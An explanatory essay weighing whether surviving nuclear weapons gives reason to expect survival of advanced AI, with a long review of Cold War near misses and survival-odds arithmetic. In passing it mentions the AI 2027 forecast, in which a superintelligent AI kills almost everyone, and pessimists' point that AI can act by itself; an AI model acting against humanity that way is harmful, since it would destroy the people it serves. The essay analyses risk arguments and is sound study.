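# Does Surviving Nuclear Weapons Give Reason to Expect Survival of Advanced AI?

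## What does "we survived nuclear weapons" say about AI?

The nuclear reassurance is the argument that because humanity survived nuclear weapons, it can expect to survive advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including improving AI. People nearly always make this argument in reply to someone, often a researcher in the field, who warns of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. They answer that serious people once gave the same kind of warning about the bomb, and everyone is still here. Pessimists think advanced AI carries a serious risk of such a catastrophe, while optimists think the risk is small or manageable.

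On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), then gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, described both warnings but said he worries more about people using AI to hurt other people. Ten days after Coxon resigned, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) made the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He called such fears extravagant and "hardly new", and spent most of the short essay on the Cold War.

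### The nuclear record

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 140,000 people by the end of that year and the Nagasaki bomb about 70,000, according to the Associated Press' *Hiroshima observes 81st atomic bomb anniversary, calls for a nuclear-free world* (2026). No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since.

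States kept building them anyway. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally they keep up to date, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that the number of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to roughly 12,187 by the start of 2026. Most of the fall came in the 1990s. The United States and Russia own about 86% of the remaining warheads. About 2,100 warheads are on high alert, ready for use at short notice. The other seven nuclear-armed states are the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

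So we have survived nuclear weapons only up to now, and the danger continues. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks the world's armaments, expects the total number of nuclear warheads to start rising again in the coming years, because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly while deployment of new ones speeds up. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. An optimist can accept all of this and still point out that we have survived 81 years with nuclear weapons.

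People draw at least three arguments from this record, often together. These arguments rest on different premises and fail in different ways, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Failed prophecies

Mueller's essay mostly lists wrong predictions. Between the world wars, a British statesman warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Around the end of the Second World War, H. G. Wells thought the end of life was close. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the best-known scholars of international relations, wrote that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war", a nuclear one, and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Three years later, Jonathan Schell argued in his best-seller *The Fate of the Earth* that people would soon have to choose between extinction and ridding the earth of nuclear weapons. Neither extinction nor disarmament followed.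 On Mueller's account, people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and are now alarmed about AI.

Written out, the argument is:

1. Prominent people have repeatedly predicted that some new technology or rivalry would destroy civilisation, and they made some of their most confident predictions about nuclear weapons.
2. Those predictions failed.
3. Today's warnings about AI are predictions of the same kind.
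4. So today's warnings about AI are probably wrong.

Mueller had been working on the nuclear half of this for years. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he argued that people have long exaggerated both the destructive reach of nuclear weapons and their influence on history, and that the major powers had enough reason to avoid another world war without them. This is a stronger claim than that predictions of catastrophe were wrong, because it implies that the danger was never very great.

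Others make the argument more broadly. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts nuclear war first in a long list of predicted catastrophes, followed by overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution, global warming and finally AI. It concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had already expressed scepticism about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, also links the two fears in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He borrows the title from Tom Lehrer's cheerful 1959 song about nuclear holocaust and compares the song with *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

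Some people make the same kind of argument from past fears unrelated to weapons. The AI researcher Yann LeCun once compared fear of AI to old fears about coffee, as algon33 notes in *the doomers were right*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attacked that comparison and the whole way of arguing behind it in an essay released in audio as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). His first objection is that one false alarm shows only that false alarms exist, which everybody already knew. By the same logic, he says, you could conclude that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

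Alexander's second objection is stronger. He points out that for every panic over nothing there is a danger that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco, leaded petrol or OxyContin. Anyone who uses "remember the false alarms" as a rule of thumb has to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so or could. A single example is weak evidence even if it is drawn at random from all past worries, and it is almost no evidence if the speaker picked it because it came out well. Alexander admits that his own side also picks its examples, for instance when it retells the story of Ernest Rutherford dismissing atomic energy shortly before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

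This criticism applies less to nuclear weapons than to coffee. The bomb is the obvious comparison, and pessimists bring it up themselves, so nobody has to search through history to find it. The people who warned about it included physicists who had built it, and they feared harm on roughly the scale that AI researchers now fear. If an optimist may pick only one precedent, nuclear weapons are the fair choice.

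Nuclear war is still only one case, and people disagree about how to score it. *Memetic Judo #1*, a pessimist's collection of answers to the "doomsday prophets" charge, includes a list by Will Petillo that counts only dooms with wide backing among relevant experts. Petillo marks the fear of overpopulation as false, the ozone hole as real and averted, climate change as probably real had nobody acted and probably mostly averted, and nuclear war as real and averted. The list has only four items, and Petillo says he was working from memory. But he counts nuclear war as a danger that people worked to escape, while Mueller looks at the same 81 years and counts a failed prediction. The absence of nuclear war fits either description, so the argument from failed prophecies also needs evidence that the danger was small all along. Mueller tries to supply that evidence in *Atomic Obsession*, but most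 people who repeat the argument do not.

Some of the predictions listed as failures were also partly right. Mueller places the British statesman's warning in the aftermath of the gas attacks of the First World War, but the speaker, Stanley Baldwin, was talking about aircraft in 1932, in a passage Palladium quotes at length. He was wrong about the end of civilisation, but the next war did come, aircraft did burn cities, and by Palladium's own estimate the war killed around seven percent of Europe's people. Palladium also concedes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate apart from the trend. A pattern in who believes in doom may explain why the belief spreads, but it cannot establish whether a particular prediction is correct.

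Morgenthau said that nothing could be done, whereas Hubinger, one of today's pessimists, put the risk at more than 10%. Mueller jokes that if people are still here in ten years, the alarmists can announce that they were "90 percent right". The joke is fair, since a safe decade does little to discredit a 10% forecast, but that also weakens Mueller's argument. Someone who starts out evenly split between the view that AI carries a 10% chance of extinction this decade and the view that it carries none should still hold the 10% view with about 47% confidence after a safe decade. Survival is strong evidence against a forecast of certain disaster but only weak evidence against a forecast of 10%. Mueller's list consists largely of people who sounded certain, so premise 3 is the weak point in the argument.

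### Restraint

Halfway through his essay Mueller changes arguments. He quotes, with approval, a *New York Times* editorial of the same morning: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." This has nothing to do with the prophets' record. It is a claim about what societies are able to do:

1. Nuclear weapons were dangerous, and societies restrained them once they decided to.
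2. AI is dangerous in a way that societies can also restrain.
3. Societies will decide to restrain AI, and will do it in time.
4. So humanity can expect to survive AI.

The strongest version of this argument is the best of the three. The Cold War was close to a worst case for restraint. Two hostile powers with incompatible ideologies raced each other in secret, neither trusted the other, and the world began with no treaties or habits for handling such weapons. The optimist argues that if people managed nuclear weapons under those conditions, they can manage a technology whose leading developers are mostly companies subject to their own countries' laws.

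Mueller's own example fits the claim only loosely. He points to the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe, the division of Germany and the arms race all ended with almost no fighting. These events ended a political quarrel. Kristensen and colleagues show that the large cut in warheads came in the same years, so the end of the quarrel did lead to some restraint of the weapon, but the states involved kept thousands of warheads. The quarrel also ended four decades after the danger began, so something else has to explain survival until then, whether treaties, fear of retaliation or luck.

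The reassurance depends on premise 3, which people tend to leave out. The editorial's sentence includes the condition "once it decides to", so a pessimist can agree with all of it and add that nobody has decided yet. *Memetic Judo #1* argues that the nuclear danger was real and that people averted it by cooperating, so AI also needs an active worldwide effort. Dobie (2026) likewise discusses how people responded to earlier warnings of self-destruction, in a column titled *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*. Used this way, the nuclear record is evidence that action can succeed, but it gives much less comfort to someone who hopes that no action is necessary.

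It also fits poorly with the argument from failed prophecies. If people restrained the bomb partly because the warnings frightened them, the warnings helped prevent the disaster, and it is odd to count them as mistakes. Mueller can reply that Morgenthau's mistake was to think that nothing would help. That is true, but it means Morgenthau was wrong to be fatalistic about a real danger, and the lesson for AI would be to work on restraining it.

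### The survival record

The remaining version of the argument relies only on the number of years we have survived, not on anyone's predictions. It uses a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, as the starting estimate for a new case. For example, an insurer who knows only a driver's age starts from the accident rate for drivers of that age.

1. For 81 years humanity has lived with a technology that many informed people thought could destroy it.
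2. In that time there has been no existential catastrophe, and no use of the weapon in war after Nagasaki.
3. So long a record without a catastrophe shows that the yearly chance of one was low.
4. Advanced AI belongs in the same class as nuclear weapons.
5. So the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is probably low too.

Mueller makes a similar argument in reply to Morgenthau, who had called the international system too unstable to survive for long. Mueller says it has proved "quite stable". The argument is appealing because a count of years survived doesn't depend on anyone's imagination, while scenarios about AI can be vivid and still be wrong.

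Premise 3 looks like the safest premise but is probably the most disputed. A run of good years can result from low risk or from moderate risk and good luck, and people can only look back on a past they survived. Premise 4 relies on a base rate, which is only as good as its reference class, and this class contains one technology and one run of history. If AI is classed with electricity, the record is excellent, but if it is classed with the arrival of a more capable species, the record is poor for the species already there. A careful optimist would therefore claim less than line 5, treating the nuclear record as a starting estimate and revising it as evidence about AI itself comes in. This weaker claim is hard to object to. How far to revise the estimate depends on how much AI differs from nuclear weapons, which is what pessimists and optimists mostly disagree about.

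### When does a difference matter?

Pessimists have four main replies. First, we survived by luck, because crises and false alarms brought nuclear war close more than once. Second, only a few states have ever had the bomb, whereas many companies and governments can build or obtain powerful AI. Third, a bomb needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which is scarce and hard to make, while software is easy to copy. Fourth, an AI system can act by itself, whereas a person must decide to use a bomb.

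The reply about luck is a disagreement about what happened in the nuclear case. The other three are disanalogies, differences between two cases that may stop a conclusion about one from carrying over to the other. Any two things differ in countless ways, so a pessimist has to show why a particular difference matters, just as an optimist has to show why a particular similarity does.

Philosophers of science have worked on how to tell the differences that count from the rest. An analogical argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines it, starts from likenesses that people already accept between two systems and infers a further one. Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book on models in science shaped the subject, laid such arguments out as a table. Hers would look something like this for the bomb and AI:

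| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Experts feared catastrophe | Experts fear catastrophe |
| Material | Mostly metal | Software running on chips |
| Key input | Fissile material, scarce | Compute, scarcity disputed |
| Outcome | Survival so far | Survival? |

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The rows show what Hesse called horizontal relations, the ways in which the two cases are alike or unlike. The columns show vertical relations, the ways in which the features of one case depend on one another. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hesse thought an analogy was fruitful when the corresponding features were similar and causal relations connected the features within each case. She also required that the new case not be known to lack any essential property or causal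 relation of the known case.

According to *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, objected that Hesse still relied too heavily on horizontal relations (the rows) and on vague ideas of what makes an analogy good. He built his own account around the different kinds of vertical relation. It requires a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the outcome. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case and that no critical difference prevents it. By this standard, the fact that nuclear weapons and AI are both dangerous technologies gives little reason to expect that we will survive AI until someone explains which features of the nuclear case led to survival.

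Four questions follow for any difference that a pessimist puts forward:

1. Is the difference real?
2. Did the feature help cause humanity's survival of nuclear weapons?
3. Does AI lack both that feature and anything that could do the same job?
4. Does the difference also favour the optimist in some other respect?

The first question concerns a row of Hesse's table. The questions about causes and substitutes concern the columns, and they provide the analysis that Bartha asks for. The question of whether a difference cuts both ways is a more practical addition. The same feature can make AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect and less dangerous in another, and people in an argument tend to mention only the respect that suits them. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal formal scheme for analogical reasoning, so the answers will depend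 on history and engineering. A difference that passes all four questions makes the nuclear precedent somewhat less reassuring, but it proves nothing about doom, and the case that AI is dangerous has to come from facts about AI.

One trivial difference is that bombs are metal and AI is software. If warheads had been made of a ceramic, with the same yield, price and difficulty of manufacture, the Cold War would have gone no differently. Being metal therefore did not help humanity survive, and the difference needs no further examination.

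One serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone who holds a finished AI model can copy it. The difference is only partial, because building a leading model takes a great deal of compute and the best chips are also hard to make. Scarcity very plausibly helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine. It did much less to stop those states from using their weapons, since between them they had enough material for some 70,000 warheads. So scarcity can explain part of humanity's survival, but not why the long standoff between Washington and Moscow did not end in nuclear war. Whether AI has a substitute for this scarcity depends on whether governments can control chips in a similar way to enriched uranium, which is an empirical question about supply chains and inspectors. Easy copying also gives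 some reason for optimism, since it lets models reach people who are trying to build defences.

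## How close did nuclear war come, and did luck prevent it?

Pessimists who say we survived nuclear weapons by luck are claiming both that nuclear war came close and that nobody had arranged for whatever prevented it. One can be true without the other. If an operator wrongly reports an attack, and a second radar built to catch such mistakes shows an empty sky, the world may have been minutes from disaster and still have survived because of good engineering.

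People survive a near miss (an event that could have led to nuclear use but did not) by luck if their survival depended on something no one had arranged. They survive it by a designed check if someone had put a person, rule or machine in place to stop that kind of mistake, and it worked. A rough test is to imagine the same fault on another night, with a different crew who are equally qualified and follow their instructions. Survival was due to the check if that crew would also have caught the mistake, and to luck if it depended on who happened to be on duty.

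Whether checks or luck prevented nuclear war matters to the argument from the survival record. A check that worked in 1980 would probably have worked in 1981 too, which fits with a low yearly danger. A lucky escape suggests that the danger was higher than the quiet years make it look, though nobody can estimate a yearly probability from a handful of escapes without further assumptions.

### Petrov and the five missiles

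The best-known near miss began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A false alarm was especially dangerous that month. On 1 September a Soviet interceptor had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

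According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet ground radars could detect a warhead only once it rose over the horizon, which gave the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. The satellites monitored the American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines and could extend the warning to about 30 minutes.

Petrov described the night in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren went off and a large red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike". No rule limited how long he could think before reporting. He sat for a few seconds, unable to move.

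He doubted the screen because he expected an American attack to be massive, and it showed only five missiles. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of verification, which struck him as too clean. Another group of operators told him that they saw no missiles, although under the rules the computer's reading was supposed to decide. He later put the odds at 50-50. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) quotes him telling a *Washington Post* reporter, "I had a funny feeling in my gut". He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded 23 minutes later, he knew that he had been right.

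By his own account, Petrov told his superiors about the alarm and said that it was false. People often tell the story as if he had hidden the alarm from them, and the BBC's article opens that way.

The satellite probably detected sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line when the siren went off. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, and the computer would have counted another launch as each new cloud caught the light. The Soviet designers had chosen a low, grazing angle of view to keep stray light out, but near the equinox that angle let far more of it in. This is an inference from orbits and optics, since nobody has produced a record of the clouds. It fits with the fact that the Soviet Union apparently stationed a satellite over the Atlantic the next year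 to watch the same missile fields from a second direction.

### Who stood between Petrov and a launch order

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. At least three command centres above him assessed alarms (those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff), and only the country's top leaders could order a strike. Some of these people may have known about the alarm before he rang. Forden and colleagues think computers may have forwarded it automatically, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for information.

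Pavel Podvig, one of the three authors and a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has since argued that Petrov acted bravely and correctly but did not save the world. Podvig says that the Soviet Union did not have a policy of launch on warning, under which a country fires as soon as its sensors detect an attack, although the popular story assumes that it did. Soviet forces planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with what survived. During the 1980s Moscow was working towards firing while an attack was still landing, but that also meant waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. On a satellite alarm alone, the General Staff could at most issue a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate but did not launch anything.

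However, the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that gets government records declassified, published a CIA study which concluded that Soviet doctrine did include launch on warning and a strong bias towards striking first if a NATO attack looked imminent. The CIA's analysts worked from Warsaw Pact military writings, and much of the Russian record that could settle the matter remains closed.

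Even if the CIA was right about the doctrine, an alarm from one set of satellites would have been weak grounds for acting on it. In the PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), the retired Russian general Vasily Lata says that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the control loop. The main warning centre also had to compare any alarm with other sensors before it told the leadership. The article is openly hostile to Petrov's fame and calls the night routine, which is hard to believe given that an investigation followed. But its account of the procedure agrees with Podvig's. Ground radars could also have exposed a false alarm, because real warheads would have come into their view about 15 minutes before landing.

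The Soviet Union had several checks above Petrov, but nobody found out whether they worked. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), notes that the General Staff accepted Petrov's verdict immediately, and takes this as a sign that its officers did not seriously expect an attack. Their quick acceptance also means that they never had to judge the alarm without his help. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack.

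Whether Petrov's response was luck depends on what his job was. Forden and colleagues say that his centre existed to validate the satellites' warnings, in which case he was a check built into the system, and the check worked. The PIR Center's author says that analysing the situation was not among his duties. Petrov's own view was closer to the second. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, he thought that the others would have raised the alarm, and he told the BBC that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". His retellings vary on some points, including how much the other operators' report influenced him, and he was not the best judge of what his colleagues would have done. But if he was right about them, it was luck that the first layer held.

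### A blocked stairway on B-59

The Cuban missile crisis included a case with far fewer layers. On 27 October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, had to surface at night with exhausted batteries while American ships and aircraft hunted it. The National Security Archive (2022) used Soviet submariners' recollections to reconstruct what happened next.

The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and saw searchlights, aircraft passing 20 or 30 metres overhead and bursts of cannon fire. He thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him.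 The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

It is hard to find a designed safeguard in this. Arkhipov, the brigade's only chief of staff, could have been on any of the four submarines it sent out, and no planner had counted on a man with a signal lamp getting stuck in the way. The best-known version, in which three officers had to agree before firing and Arkhipov cast the only vote against, sounds more like a safeguard than the scene on the tower does.

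The evidence is thin, though, consisting of several second-hand accounts and an evasive talk that Arkhipov gave in Moscow in 1997. Savitsky died without leaving a public account. In his talk, Arkhipov described the lights and the gunfire, offered as a hypothetical that a commander might have dived and assumed he was at war, and left out his own role. He used the word "nuclear" only when he mentioned a newspaper headline. The men who say that Savitsky called for the torpedo did not witness the exchange on the tower, and one of them commanded a different submarine. A report that the commanders drafted two months after the crisis omits the incident, but they had good reason to hide it, so the omission proves little. Nor does anyone know how Kennedy and Khrushchev would have responded to a nuclear attack on American warships that day.

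### The screens at NORAD

The American false alarms are much better documented. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on the way by the National Security Archive's count. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the alarm to attack-simulation software that staff were using to test the computers, and corrects press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The simulation had somehow crossed into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

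Seven months later, a 46-cent computer chip failed. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally a row of zeros, to show that the line was working. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Podvig, in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), reconstructs the night of 3 June almost minute by minute. At 2.25 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By 2.27 the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A minute later NORAD replied that no sensor had detected anything, but the warnings continued, with 2,020 land-based missiles reported at 2.31 and later 220 that had supposedly already landed. At 2.49, although every command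 post was convinced that the data were false, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert to the second of three levels of emergency conference. The third would have brought in the president. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific, and the last alert ended at 2.58. The fault recurred three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

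In both years, staff called off the alerts because the satellites and radars detected no attack. Engineers had designed those sensors to provide a separate check, and some command centres received part of the data directly rather than through NORAD's faulty computer. A different crew on a different night would have seen the same readings.

Podvig is less impressed than that suggests. Operators kept giving weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see that the sensors had detected nothing, and he finds no good reason for raising the alert to the second level. The message that caused the problem was meant to test the circuits, but it created a new way for the system to fail.

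President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning telling him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then another raising the number to 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him that other sensors showed no attack. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely, because 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced and the 1979 screens showed 1,400.

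### Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians disagree about whether it nearly led to nuclear war.

The case for a near miss starts with Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. He saw signs of unusual Soviet activity during the exercise and advised his commander not to raise American readiness. He learned only afterwards that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He came to think war had been close and said so in a memorandum when he retired in 1989. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board then investigated and concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The Week's *Newly declassified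 documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists further Soviet measures, including the movement of nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions.

Miles thinks the war scare is a myth. In the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, he found that officials knew the exercise's script in advance and expected it to go as in earlier years. A senior officer of the Soviet General Staff said they listened to NATO's nuclear-release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. Soviet-bloc forces ended their alert on 9 November, the day NATO's script turned nuclear, which would be an odd time to do so if they feared an attack. Most claims of a war scare go back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer and British double agent, and to a telegram that nobody has found.

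In response to the Perroots memorandum, Miles (2021) argues in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that an alert in selected air units does not prove that crews loaded live nuclear bombs, and that leaders who expected a NATO attack would have alerted much more of their forces. The National Security Archive replies by citing a February 1984 analysis in which the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to tell from real preparations for attack.

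Miles has the stronger evidence about what leaders in Moscow believed, and the Board has some evidence about what certain air units did. Both could be right. If so, the greater danger was that each side's air forces would answer the other's alert with a bigger one, rather than that Moscow would launch a surprise strike. Perroots and his commander declined to take the first step in that escalation. The Board's explanation, quoted in Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021), was that officers "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance", so if this was a near miss, they were lucky to choose correctly.

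The last of the famous cases came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes of the alarm, the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, so tracking made up for the failed notification. Relations with Washington were also good, and a single rocket would have been an unusual way to launch a surprise attack. It remains unclear how worried anyone in Moscow was, because most of what the public knows comes from Yeltsin's remarks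 and later recollections.

### The case for luck and the case for prudence

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, reviewed 13 such cases and concluded that the world had "been lucky". It argues that shared belief in deterrence (preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation) is not enough to explain why nuclear weapons went unused, and that on several occasions individuals prevented disaster, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance". The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, argues in other work that people look back at a crisis that ended well and assume somebody had it under control. In some cases, he argues, the weapons went unused because control failed in a fortunate way, or for reasons unrelated to control.

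Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, reached a related view by studying the American military as an organisation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treated the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as the kind of accident that complex systems will keep producing, however careful their operators are. He also thought they ended harmlessly partly because of timing. If the false warnings had appeared during a serious confrontation, or while the Soviet Union was testing missiles, nervous commanders might have launched their bombers or done something worse. This complicates the verdict on NORAD, because the sensors were a designed check, but it was chance that the chip failed in a week without a confrontation.

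The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined a longer list of 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, and denied that luck explains why none led to nuclear war. He judged that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible, and that the incidents came less close to nuclear war than their reputation suggests.

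Part of this disagreement is about whether human judgment counts as part of the safety system. When an officer departs from his instructions, Chatham House concludes that the system failed and a person happened to rescue it, while Tertrais counts a careful human being as part of why the system is safe. Tertrais's view is stronger than it may sound, because almost everyone who handles nuclear weapons knows what the weapons do and is afraid of starting a war by mistake. If nearly any officer in Petrov's position would have hesitated over a warning of five missiles, then his hesitation was dependable rather than lucky, even though no rule required it.

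That defence fits June 1980, when nobody at any command post wanted to believe the screens, but it fits B-59 poorly. One experienced officer there was calm, while Savitsky, who was just as afraid of war, moved to use the torpedo. His fear made him more dangerous because he believed that the war had already started. The dozens of incidents on the long list that were never serious can't show that the serious ones were safe, so the serious ones should count most in judging the risk.

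Some sceptics of nuclear alarm are more modest than Tertrais. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that alarm has often gone beyond the facts, but also says that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war". Historians still disagree about what caused the First World War, despite millions of pages of documents, so it would be surprising if they agreed about why a third world war has not happened.

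### Why the same escape reassures some people and frightens others

Psychology partly explains why readers of the same history disagree so widely. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, ran experiments on this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one, participants judged a fictional manager overseeing an unmanned spacecraft who, short of time, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. The manager made the same decisions in every version, and only the ending changed. In one ending, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a serious problem, but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost.

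Participants treated a lucky escape as a success, rating the manager saved by the sun about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and well above the one who lost the craft. In a further experiment, people who had learned of earlier near misses were more willing to drive a simulated Mars rover into risky weather, although the near misses had not made the weather any safer.

Near misses do not always have this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later compared two ways of describing an escape from hazards such as hurricanes, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen became complacent and less inclined to protect themselves. When the description emphasized how nearly the damage had occurred, people saw a disaster that almost happened, and the complacency went away.

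Optimists about nuclear history tend to tell it in the first way and pessimists in the second. Officials also leaned towards the first. After the 1979 alarm Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him. The following June the secretary of defense, Harold Brown, told Carter that more false alerts were possible but that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". He was right that people had stopped the alarms, but three alarms were too few to show that there was "no chance" of such actions.

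But the experiments can't settle how close a particular incident came to nuclear war. Dillon and Tinsley wrote their own scenarios, so they knew that the spacecraft would have been lost without the sun. Historians don't know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, so calling his case a disaster that almost happened assumes that it would have led to war. Vivid detail makes people more careful, but it can also make a distant danger feel close, which is roughly Miles's complaint about Able Archer.

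### Sorting the cases

On the evidence now available, the cases fall out like this:

| Case | What stopped it | Luck or check? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Arkhipov and a blocked stairway | Luck | Few witnesses, mostly second-hand |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Separate sensors that showed nothing | Check | Might have gone worse in a crisis |
| Petrov, 1983 | Petrov, with untested layers above him | Disputed | His duties and Soviet launch policy |
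| Able Archer, 1983 | Perroots's restraint, if anything needed stopping | Disputed | Closed Russian archives |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Radar tracking of its path | Mostly check | How seriously Moscow took it |

Pessimists can therefore reasonably say that luck played a part. If the submariners' accounts are broadly right, the B-59 incident, which happened at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, is enough to refute the idea that governments always had the weapons under control. But the evidence doesn't justify the stronger claim that luck explains the whole 81 years. The best-documented false alarms ended because of checks that people had built, and the two cases from 1983 may have been much further from war than their fame suggests.

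Optimists can add that people fixed some of the problems. The Soviet Union apparently gave its satellites a second angle of view, and NORAD changed the message that had carried the false numbers. They could make these repairs because the mistakes had not led to catastrophe.

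## What do 81 years without nuclear war reveal about the odds?

Arguments about near misses usually depend on what would have happened in different circumstances, which nobody can check. Counting years without nuclear war avoids that problem, since everyone agrees that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The count rules out some very high estimates of the danger, but it is consistent with a wide range of lower ones, including some that would alarm most people.

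### What the quiet years rule out

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it p. "Nuclear war" means any nuclear attack by one state on another, however limited. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for one year is 1 − p, and the chance of avoiding it for 81 years is (1 − p)^81. If the count starts in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the period is 77 years.

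| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of 77 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 68% |
| 1% | 44% | 46% |
| 2% | 19% | 21% |
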